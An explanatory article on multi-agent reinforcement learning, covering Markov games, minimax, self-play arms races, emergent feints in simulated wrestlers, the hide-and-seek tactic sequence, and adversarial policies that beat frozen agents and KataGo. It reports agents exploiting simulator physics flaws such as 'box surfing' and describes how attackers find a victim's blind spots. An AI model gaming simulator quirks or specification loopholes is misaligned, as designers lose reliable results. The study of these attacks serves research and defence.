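# Manipulation and temporary cooperation among competing reinforcement learning agents

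## How agents learn when other agents are learning too

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train players of board and video games, robots that work in the same warehouse, and software that trades in electronic markets. When the agents' interests conflict, training can produce tactics that nobody programmed, such as feints, bluffs, and alliances that last only while they are useful. Explaining these tactics requires ideas from both reinforcement learning and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

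Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define reinforcement learning as solving sequential decision problems through repeated interaction with an environment. When there is only one agent, it observes all or part of the environment's state at each step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using its policy, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable, without anyone labeling the right action in advance. The agent must also keep trying actions it currently rates lower, in case one of them is better.

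The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends after any given step. Either way, an agent with a low γ has little future reward to lose, which matters a great deal when agents meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's moves.

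### Markov games

A Markov game extends this picture to several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all players' actions, and a separate reward for each player. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied them to learning agents using a tiny version of soccer.

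Two players stand on a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. Each turn, both choose to move one square in one of four directions or stand still, and the computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to move onto the other's square stays put, and the other player gets or keeps the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. The state is the position of both players and the ball. A defender can block an attacker by standing where the attacker wants to go, so a clever defender can stop any attacker who always makes the same choice in the same state, and the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random.

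Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two came from Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action and takes the best one, without accounting for what the opponent does. The other two came from minimax-Q, a variant that values each position by the worst the opponent could do there. One of the Q-learned policies won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. Despite that record, the Q-learned policy won none of its games against its challenger, and neither did the other Q-learned policy. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of theirs, while a perfect worst-case policy would have won 50%.

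### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Grid soccer is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Dividing a fixed pot between two players is strategically much the same, since shifting a player's rewards by a constant typically leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In a team game, all players receive the same reward and only need to coordinate. In a zero-sum game with three or more players, the total is still fixed, but two players can profit together at a third's expense. The many remaining games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Pure two-player conflict is rare among possible games. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games with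 random payoffs and found few that came close to a constant sum.

Much of AI's success in games nonetheless comes from this rare class, and there is a mathematical reason. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write x and y for the two players' mixed strategies (the probabilities with which they choose each action) and A for the table of payoffs to the first player. Then

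$$\max_x \min_y \, x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x \, x^\top A y = V.$$

The left side is the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The middle expression is the lowest expected payoff the opponent can hold that player to. Because the two are equal, a player could announce its optimal strategy and lose nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, V is 0 and the optimal strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time. Shapley's work extends the result to discounted two-player zero-sum Markov games.

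So an opponent can feint, bluff or study a minimax player for any length of time without pushing that player's average payoff below V. But the minimax strategy doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also holds only for the exact minimax policy, and a neural network that approximates one can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

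Players can also work out a worst-case guarantee in other games, but it may be far less than they could earn. For example, suppose two teammates each choose A or B and earn 10 apiece if they match and nothing if they don't. Choosing at random guarantees a player an average of 5 whatever the partner does, but agreeing on A would earn each of them 10.

With three players, the guarantee can be worthless. Suppose each player names one of the other two, and any two who name each other each take half a point from the third. The third player then loses a full point, the worst result in the game, and no player can rule this out by acting alone. A player needs a partner to be safe, but partners can defect, so alliances create new dilemmas.

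The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing, so a player who looks only at the worst case defects. Two such players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

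The game is one of a wider family called social dilemmas, for which Hughes and colleagues give exact conditions. Mutual cooperation must pay more than both mutual defection (here 3 > 1) and being exploited (3 > 0). There must also be greed, meaning that exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating (5 > 3), or fear, meaning that mutual defection pays more than being exploited (1 > 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both. It also meets the stricter condition that players earn more by both cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other (6 > 5 for each player over two rounds).

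### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to both cooperation (earning 5 rather than 3) and defection (earning 1 rather than 0). Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to all the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided players may randomise.

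In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibria are exactly the minimax solutions, and each player gets the same payoff in all of them. Nash equilibria have weaker guarantees in other games. The only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The two teammates have three equilibria (both choose A, both choose B, or both toss a coin), worth 10, 10 and 5 to each of them, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no way to choose among them. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can add equilibria in which the players cooperate, because each can punish the other later for defecting.

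*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. The measure is the first player's return when only it switches to a best response, minus its return when only the second player does. The difference is zero at equilibrium, and a large difference means that an opponent could heavily exploit at least one of the policies. Littman's challengers were a practical form of the same test.

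### A moving target

Equilibrium describes a point at which learning could stop, but agents may never reach it. In the simplest approach, each agent is a naive learner, which improves its own reward while treating the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) explains that this breaks an assumption behind single-agent methods. The next state and the reward depend on every agent's actions, so when another agent updates its policy, the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences. The agent's estimates are then out of date, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

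In rock-paper-scissors, if one agent drifts toward rock, the other learns to play paper, the first then learns scissors, and the two may keep cycling. Theoretical guarantees are limited. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues reported that minimax-Q can guarantee optimal play against any opponent in zero-sum games, that guarantees in team games need strong assumptions about the other agents, and that no method based on learning action values had a known guarantee of convergence in other kinds of game. Six years later, Albrecht and colleagues still described the known results as confined to restricted settings. Naive learners also do not always reach the expected equilibrium. The textbook recounts an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes in which idealised Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma can behave chaotically, never settling, and earn more on average than they would from mutual defection.

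In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to any deployed policy, and that the more it exploits a regularity in their behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour. This is a general argument from a position paper, but Littman's two Q-learned soccer policies are a small example. Without changing, they won over 99% of their games against a random player but none against challengers trained to beat them.

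In self-play, developers train an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does. Some researchers also use the term for any training in which all agents run the same algorithm. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, describe the result as a natural curriculum, because an opponent of equal skill is always about the right difficulty. A sequence of tasks that agents set one another in this way is now called an autocurriculum. When Bansal and colleagues trained agents only against the latest version of the opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random older versions was steadier and produced more robust policies. Practising against old versions also helps with forgetting, a known weakness of self-play in which an agent loses the ability to counter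 a tactic that its recent opponents have stopped using.

### Emergent behaviour and manipulation

Bansal and colleagues list "fooling opponents" among the skills their simulated wrestlers and footballers learned. Such behaviour is emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. In their sumo game, the winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. The designers also gave small rewards for things like standing and moving forward, but none for deception, and they phased these rewards out over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training.

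Whether a behavior is emergent has to be checked case by case, however. In the same project's penalty shoot-out, a successful defender earned 500 extra points for having touched the ball and another 500 for still being on its feet, because the designers found this made the defending look more realistic. Touching the ball was therefore not emergent in the same sense, though how an agent did it might have been.

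Manipulation is harder to define. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in proposed definitions: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. Recent work on chatbots tends to treat covertness as central. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them.

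For agents in games, a functional definition is easier to apply. Manipulation is behaviour that benefits an agent because of how it changes what another agent sees, believes, does or learns. One can test for it by asking whether the behaviour would still help if the other agent's response were fixed. Running faster would still win a race, so it isn't manipulation, but a feint is, because it gains nothing against an opponent that doesn't react. This definition keeps the incentive from Carroll and colleagues' list and drops the other three ingredients, which makes it broad. It covers open threats and punishments that teach a rival to cooperate, as well as tricks ordinarily called manipulative.

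An agent can influence an opponent at three points:

- **What it observes.** A policy turns observations into actions, and in a physical game those observations include the other player's body. By moving in odd ways, an agent may be able to push the opponent's network into a bad action. This can work even on an opponent with a frozen policy and no memory.
- **What it believes.** The opponent may see everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a game in which a defender knows whether it is strong or weak, and the attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. The attacker does best to attack only when the defender retreats. A weak defender that stands its ground escapes attack, because the attacker takes it for a strong one.
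- **How it learns.** The rewards an opponent collects today determine its next policy update. An agent can give up points now in order to steer that update, a tactic called opponent shaping. It only works on an opponent that is still learning.

The boundaries aren't perfectly sharp. A neural network has no separate, labelled part that stores beliefs, so researchers usually infer what an agent believes from how it acts.

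The same caution applies to "fool", "bluff" and "betray". Each word describes an effect on an opponent, who steps the wrong way, folds the better hand or loses a partner's support. Training can produce these effects without any plan, since an update raises the probability of whatever came before the reward. Carroll and colleagues reserve "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective. They note that this is hard to establish when a system's model of the world is implicit, as it often is.

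In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) draw a warning for AI research from the 1970s, when researchers believed they had taught sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Nim once used sixteen signs in a row to ask repeatedly for an orange. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, came to suspect that Nim had learned only that more signing brought the treat sooner. Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out that AI systems scheme, but they ask researchers to test the more mundane explanation first and to avoid describing the systems in mental terms that the evidence does not support.

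Intent can also be defined purely by behaviour. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the weak defender intends to prevent an attack if it would have retreated honestly against an attacker that was never going to attack. By that standard, a small trained network can deceive on purpose, though that is probably not what most people take the phrase to mean. The definition suggests a useful experiment in which a trained agent, with no further learning, faces an opponent that ignores its feints. If the agent stops feinting, that is some evidence of planning, but if it continues, habit is enough to explain the behaviour.

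## Tactics that arise from arms races in self-play

When two learning agents compete, each improvement by one changes what the other has to learn. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue that this could spare researchers from designing ever more training tasks by hand. They imagine one player placing black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

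An autocurriculum can arise in a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders at first simply run away. As the seekers get better at chasing, running earns the hiders less. Building a barrier, which previously offered little advantage, now earns more than running. Once a hider happens to build one, the learning algorithm makes barrier-building more likely. Chasing then stops working, so the seekers can earn more by learning to get past barriers. The relative value of each side's tactics has changed under the same rules and rewards.

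Each competing agent follows its own reward, and changes in the other's behaviour carry it into situations it hasn't met before, so neither needs to be curious to explore. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They also separate the choice of a tactic from the skill of carrying it out. Blocking a runner takes a lot of skill, so competition can produce better blockers even when the basic choices stay the same. In rock-paper-scissors, where the moves take no skill, competition can only cycle through the same three moves.

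### Wrestling, blocking and penalty kicks

In 2017, Bansal and colleagues used self-play to train simulated bodies, some human-shaped and some four-legged "ants", in four games. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to opposite ends. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent runs and the other blocks. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or out of the ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The stakes were broadly the same in all four games, at 1,000 points. Both players lost 1,000 points for a drawn sumo match or an unfinished race, so these games weren't strictly zero-sum, and stalling was as bad as losing.

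An untrained humanoid can't stand up, let alone win by accident, hence the early practice rewards. The reward at step t was

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

where s is the practice reward, R is the result of the match, and the indicator makes R count only at the final step T. The weight α fell steadily to zero early in training. Agents that kept their practice rewards throughout lost clearly to agents that didn't. The sumo wrestlers among them just stood up and moved toward the centre, and the kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. So the fighting tactics seem to have come from the match result rather than from the practice rewards.

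Blockers learned to raise their arms, and runners learned to duck under them. Other agents learned to tackle opponents, topple them with their legs or butt them with their heads. In one sumo run, an agent charged and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. One kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball, apparently to fool a defender that had learned to follow its movements. Tactics often differed between training runs with different random seeds. These descriptions come from watching the agents play, so they are better evidence of what the moves looked like than of how much each one helped.

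Training against only the newest rival failed, probably because an agent that falls behind and loses every match gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better. It can still beat older versions of the rival. Bansal and colleagues compared four ways of picking opponents in sumo. The table gives each group's average win rate against the other three.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoids | Ants |
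|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half of training | 63% | 36% |
| All of training | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the newest version of the opponent worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so practising against the oldest humanoids is mostly wasted time.

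Agents that trained for a very long time against one rival specialized in beating it. Training three policies together, with each playing against current and past versions of the others, produced clearly better humanoid wrestlers but made little difference for ants. Even so, other researchers later trained adversarial policies that beat agents from this project.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer sequence of tactics in a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, every hider gets 1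 point per step if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for leaving the play area, but they neither gain nor lose points for using boxes or ramps.

| Total episodes, roughly | New tactic | Why it became worth learning |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run | The reward for seeing or staying unseen |
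| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | Seekers catch hiders that only run |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in | Forts stop a simple chase |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | Ramps get seekers into forts |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | Seekers can no longer move the ramps |
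| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes as well before building | Seekers can ride any unlocked box |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues, who had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps and hadn't foreseen "box surfing". Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it moves the box too. This tactic appeared about 270 million episodes after the locked ramps. Anyone who had stopped the experiment in between could reasonably have concluded that no new tactics would emerge.

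The final defence only partly worked. The hiders' reward kept falling after it appeared, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The sequence also depended on how the researchers set up the training. In the standard setup, each update used a batch of 64,000 short chunks of experience, and the agents took 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never got that far in the episodes allotted. The agents also needed a value network, used only in training, that estimated future rewards from a complete view of the arena. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agent could see, agents trained with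 the same amount of computing never got past using ramps.

Varied surroundings also mattered. When the walls were random, all six stages appeared even with only one agent per side and a fixed set of seven boxes. Without walls, the agents reached four stages if team sizes still varied, but only two if each side had a single agent. In most of the two-stage runs, the hiders ran around holding boxes as shields. Baker and colleagues credit randomisation, but the walls also gave the hiders something to build against, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

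### Fooling an opponent and exploiting the simulator

Most of these tactics are not manipulation in the functional sense, because they don't depend on the opponent's reaction. A fort would work just as well against a seeker that walked the same route every time. It changes what the seeker sees, but staying unseen is the aim of the game, not a way to induce a mistake. The kicker's quick steps, however, gain nothing unless the defender follows them, so they are the clearest candidate for a feint in either project. The sumo wrestler's sidestep is harder to classify, because dodging a charge helps even if the opponent would have charged anyway. It counts as manipulation only if the wrestler lured the opponent into charging by standing at the edge.

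Box surfing helps seekers beat the hiders, but it relies on a quirk of the simulator and would disappear if the designers stopped agents from pushing themselves along in mid-air. A feint could survive that change but fail against a defender that ignored it. One can therefore tell the two apart by changing the physics and the opponents one at a time. Other exploits in hide-and-seek had even less to do with outwitting opponents. Some hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes, and some agents took advantage of errors in the simulated physics.

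Unexpected tactics can also arise without a flaw in the simulator. In a variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still frozen, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This tactic used ordinary pushing and building, and the rules allowed it. The designers had overlooked that trapping the seekers was the easiest way to protect the food.

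### Cycles and leagues

Leibo and colleagues warn that an arms race can also start over if agents forget how to beat an old tactic and it returns. *JiangJun* (2023) found cycles among successive self-play versions of an AlphaZero program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, so a newer version did not always beat every older one. Not all forgetting is harmful, however. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, rediscovered some standard human openings and later dropped them for other variations.

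Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that many familiar games contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then for any table of who beats whom among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce exactly those results. Roughly, each strategy can use its early moves as a code to identify itself, and the one the table marks as the loser can then lose on purpose. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

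No sensible player would use most of these strange strategies. The proof shows that cycles exist, but not that training will fall into them. Czarnecki and colleagues also propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among strategies of middling skill and few among the strongest or weakest. They found this pattern in nine games, and *JiangJun* found something similar in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi.

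The spinning top model helps explain why training against many opponents works better than training against one. In this model, strategies fall into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within layers. An agent trained to beat a single opponent may just move to another strategy in the same layer, but an agent that beats every strategy in that layer must belong to a higher one. The number of opponents needed therefore depends on the width of the layer, which could be enormous at middling skill levels.

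DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the war game StarCraft II, in a league of current agents and frozen copies of past ones. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), the league had three main agents, one for each playable race, and each had one "main exploiter" and two "league exploiters". Main agents trained against themselves and all past players, according to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019). Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. After adding a copy to the league, an exploiter could return to its starting policy and search again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. Competition was only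 part of the cause, since all the agents started by imitating human games and the designers decided which opponents each one would face.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The model proposed changes and a selection procedure kept the best programs, so this was evolution rather than reinforcement learning. When each new program had to beat up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of three-way cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%.

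### How far competition alone can go

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex environments could lead to open-ended growth in complexity. In support of this, competition in hide-and-seek gave agents a direction without anyone having to decide in advance which features of the arena were interesting. By contrast, agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations moved the boxes much less when the reward counted everything they could observe than when it counted only box positions.

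But the sequence of strategies in hide-and-seek ended after six stages, and Baker and colleagues call the game's space of strategies "inherently bounded". The skills also transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues tested agents pretrained on hide-and-seek on five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects. On three, these agents did slightly better than both agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained to seek novelty. On a test of counting boxes that had gone out of sight, they did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though hiders do something similar in every game. On the tasks that involved moving objects, policies from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Bansal and colleagues found better transfer with a humanoid wrestler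 that had to stay upright in simulated wind. At the weakest force, it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk.

In Core War, the programs improved against human-written opponents they had never faced, but the pace of change slowed and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Some slowing was inevitable, because each new champion made up a smaller share of a growing pool of opponents. Kumar and colleagues did not expect the convergence. It is weak and visible only across many runs, but it suggests that the programs were moving toward a general-purpose way of playing rather than endlessly finding new ones.

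Self-play can also train language models, in the hope that skills learned in games will carry over to other reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game, with rewards only for the final result. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained just 2 points from self-play.

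Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning gains levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won 51 to 52% of its games against a slightly older copy throughout training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the opponent got harder as the model improved. But two copies would also each win about half their games if both had stopped improving or were cycling through the same strategies, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

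Later work suggests that the variety of games matters at least as much as competition. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new games and added them to the three from *SPIRAL*. Models were first trained to imitate a larger model's self-play on these games. This alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5% to 62.5% on a different set of 13 benchmarks, and training through its own self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Across four models, this second stage added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. In the imitation stage, drawing the same number of examples from 23 families of games instead of 4 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 59.1% to 63.5%, a larger gain than it got from its own self-play.

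## Exploiting the blind spots of a trained opponent

An agent trained against one fixed opponent learns to beat that opponent rather than to play well, which is enough for an attacker. An adversarial policy exploits the weaknesses of a particular opponent, called the victim, and may be useless against any other.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such attackers by freezing the victim's policy. Suppose the attacker takes action a in state s, and the victim takes action b with probability π(b | s). If T gives the rules of the game, the attacker faces an environment in which the next state s′ has probability

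$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Neither π nor T changes, so the moving-target problem disappears and any single-agent learning method will work. The attacker needs many practice games against the victim, but it doesn't need to see inside the victim's network. Frozen victims are also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems often freeze a policy after testing it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

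### Winning without standing up

The victims were the simulated wrestlers, runners and kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, but no bonus for standing up or moving forward.

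In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet won 86% of 1,000 episodes against a runner that an ordinary blocker beat only 47% of the time. The attackers in the penalty shoot-out never stood up either, and they too did better than ordinary opponents. In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of matches, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches against the two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

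Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the blocker won by getting in the way or by being seen. They "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's body with a fixed, typical starting position, though the runner could still feel contact. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| | Against an ordinary blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees its opponent** | 47% | 86% |
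| **Runner is masked** | 78% | about 1% |

Masking made the runner almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning because the sight of it led the runner's network to choose bad actions, not because its body was in the way. This is manipulation in the functional sense, since the attacker's advantage vanished once the runner could no longer react to what the attacker did. Masking is no use as a general defence, however, because it makes the runner lose to normal blockers.

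Training the attackers produced particular postures that the victims handled badly. Strange behavior alone was not enough in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, where opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. Such opponents won 30 to 50% of the time in the penalty shoot-out, so some of the attackers' success there may reflect kickers that were unreliable anyway. The attackers also pushed activity in the victims' networks further from its normal range than random opponents did.

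Comparisons with random behaviour also matter in team games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one member of a cooperative team act at random can greatly increase the team's failure rate. An attacker that takes over a team member may therefore succeed simply because the team has lost a player.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims become more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of what the victims observe. A humanoid opponent's position takes up 24 numbers in the victim's input, and an ant's takes up 15. Attackers won at most 12% of ant sumo matches, which fits the idea. But ants, with four legs, are also steadier than humanoids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much of the input the attacker controls.

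### The ring that KataGo could not see

Simulated wrestlers are clumsy, and a much stronger player might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

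The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would choose moves the same way it did. It started with a random network and trained against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions that searched more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few stray enemy stones were enough to deny KataGo a large area it seemed to control. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

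They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a deeper weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the closed ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo doesn't detect the danger and misses many chances to save the ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the stones, often just one move before. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo with the ban on early passing removed.

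| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Search helps, but relying on it to stop the attack is impractical.

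Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This result fits poorly with the spinning-top model, because the attacker is far below KataGo in general skill.

People can use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Beating KataGo by ordinary means is much harder. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat it by two games to one, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per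 move in that match, and Shin had five hours of thinking time.

Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Humans could adapt to the other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players used the ring against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness seems common among Go programs, although the attacker's way of exploiting it was fitted to KataGo.

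### Why strong play leaves holes

Ratings measure how strong a player is on average, which is separate from how badly it can lose. KataGo's developers rate new networks by games against other KataGo networks, and they note that this may mildly inflate the ratings. Exploitability measures how badly a player can lose, as the amount by which a best response to its policy beats the game's minimax value. If a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players draw lots for colour, the minimax value is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of such games scores 0.94 on average, so its victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a game as large as Go, but every successful attacker provides a lower bound.

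A simple sum shows how the two can come apart. Let ε(s) be what a player's mistake in position s costs it, and d(s) the chance that a game reaches that position. The player's total loss is then roughly

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

The probabilities d depend on the opponent, so an attacker can change them. A fatal mistake that comes up once in 10,000 ordinary games hardly affects the player's rating, but an attacker that can steer nine games in ten to the position where the player makes that mistake will win those games.

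Self-play has trouble finding such positions, partly because Go has about 10¹⁷² positions. Volunteers have contributed about 95 million training games to KataGo's current run, which amounts to fewer than 10¹¹ positions even at 1,000 per game. Size can't be the whole explanation, since human players see far fewer positions and handle rings well. Another reason is that two copies of the same program share the same misjudgements. If both evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so they rarely play the games that would correct the error.

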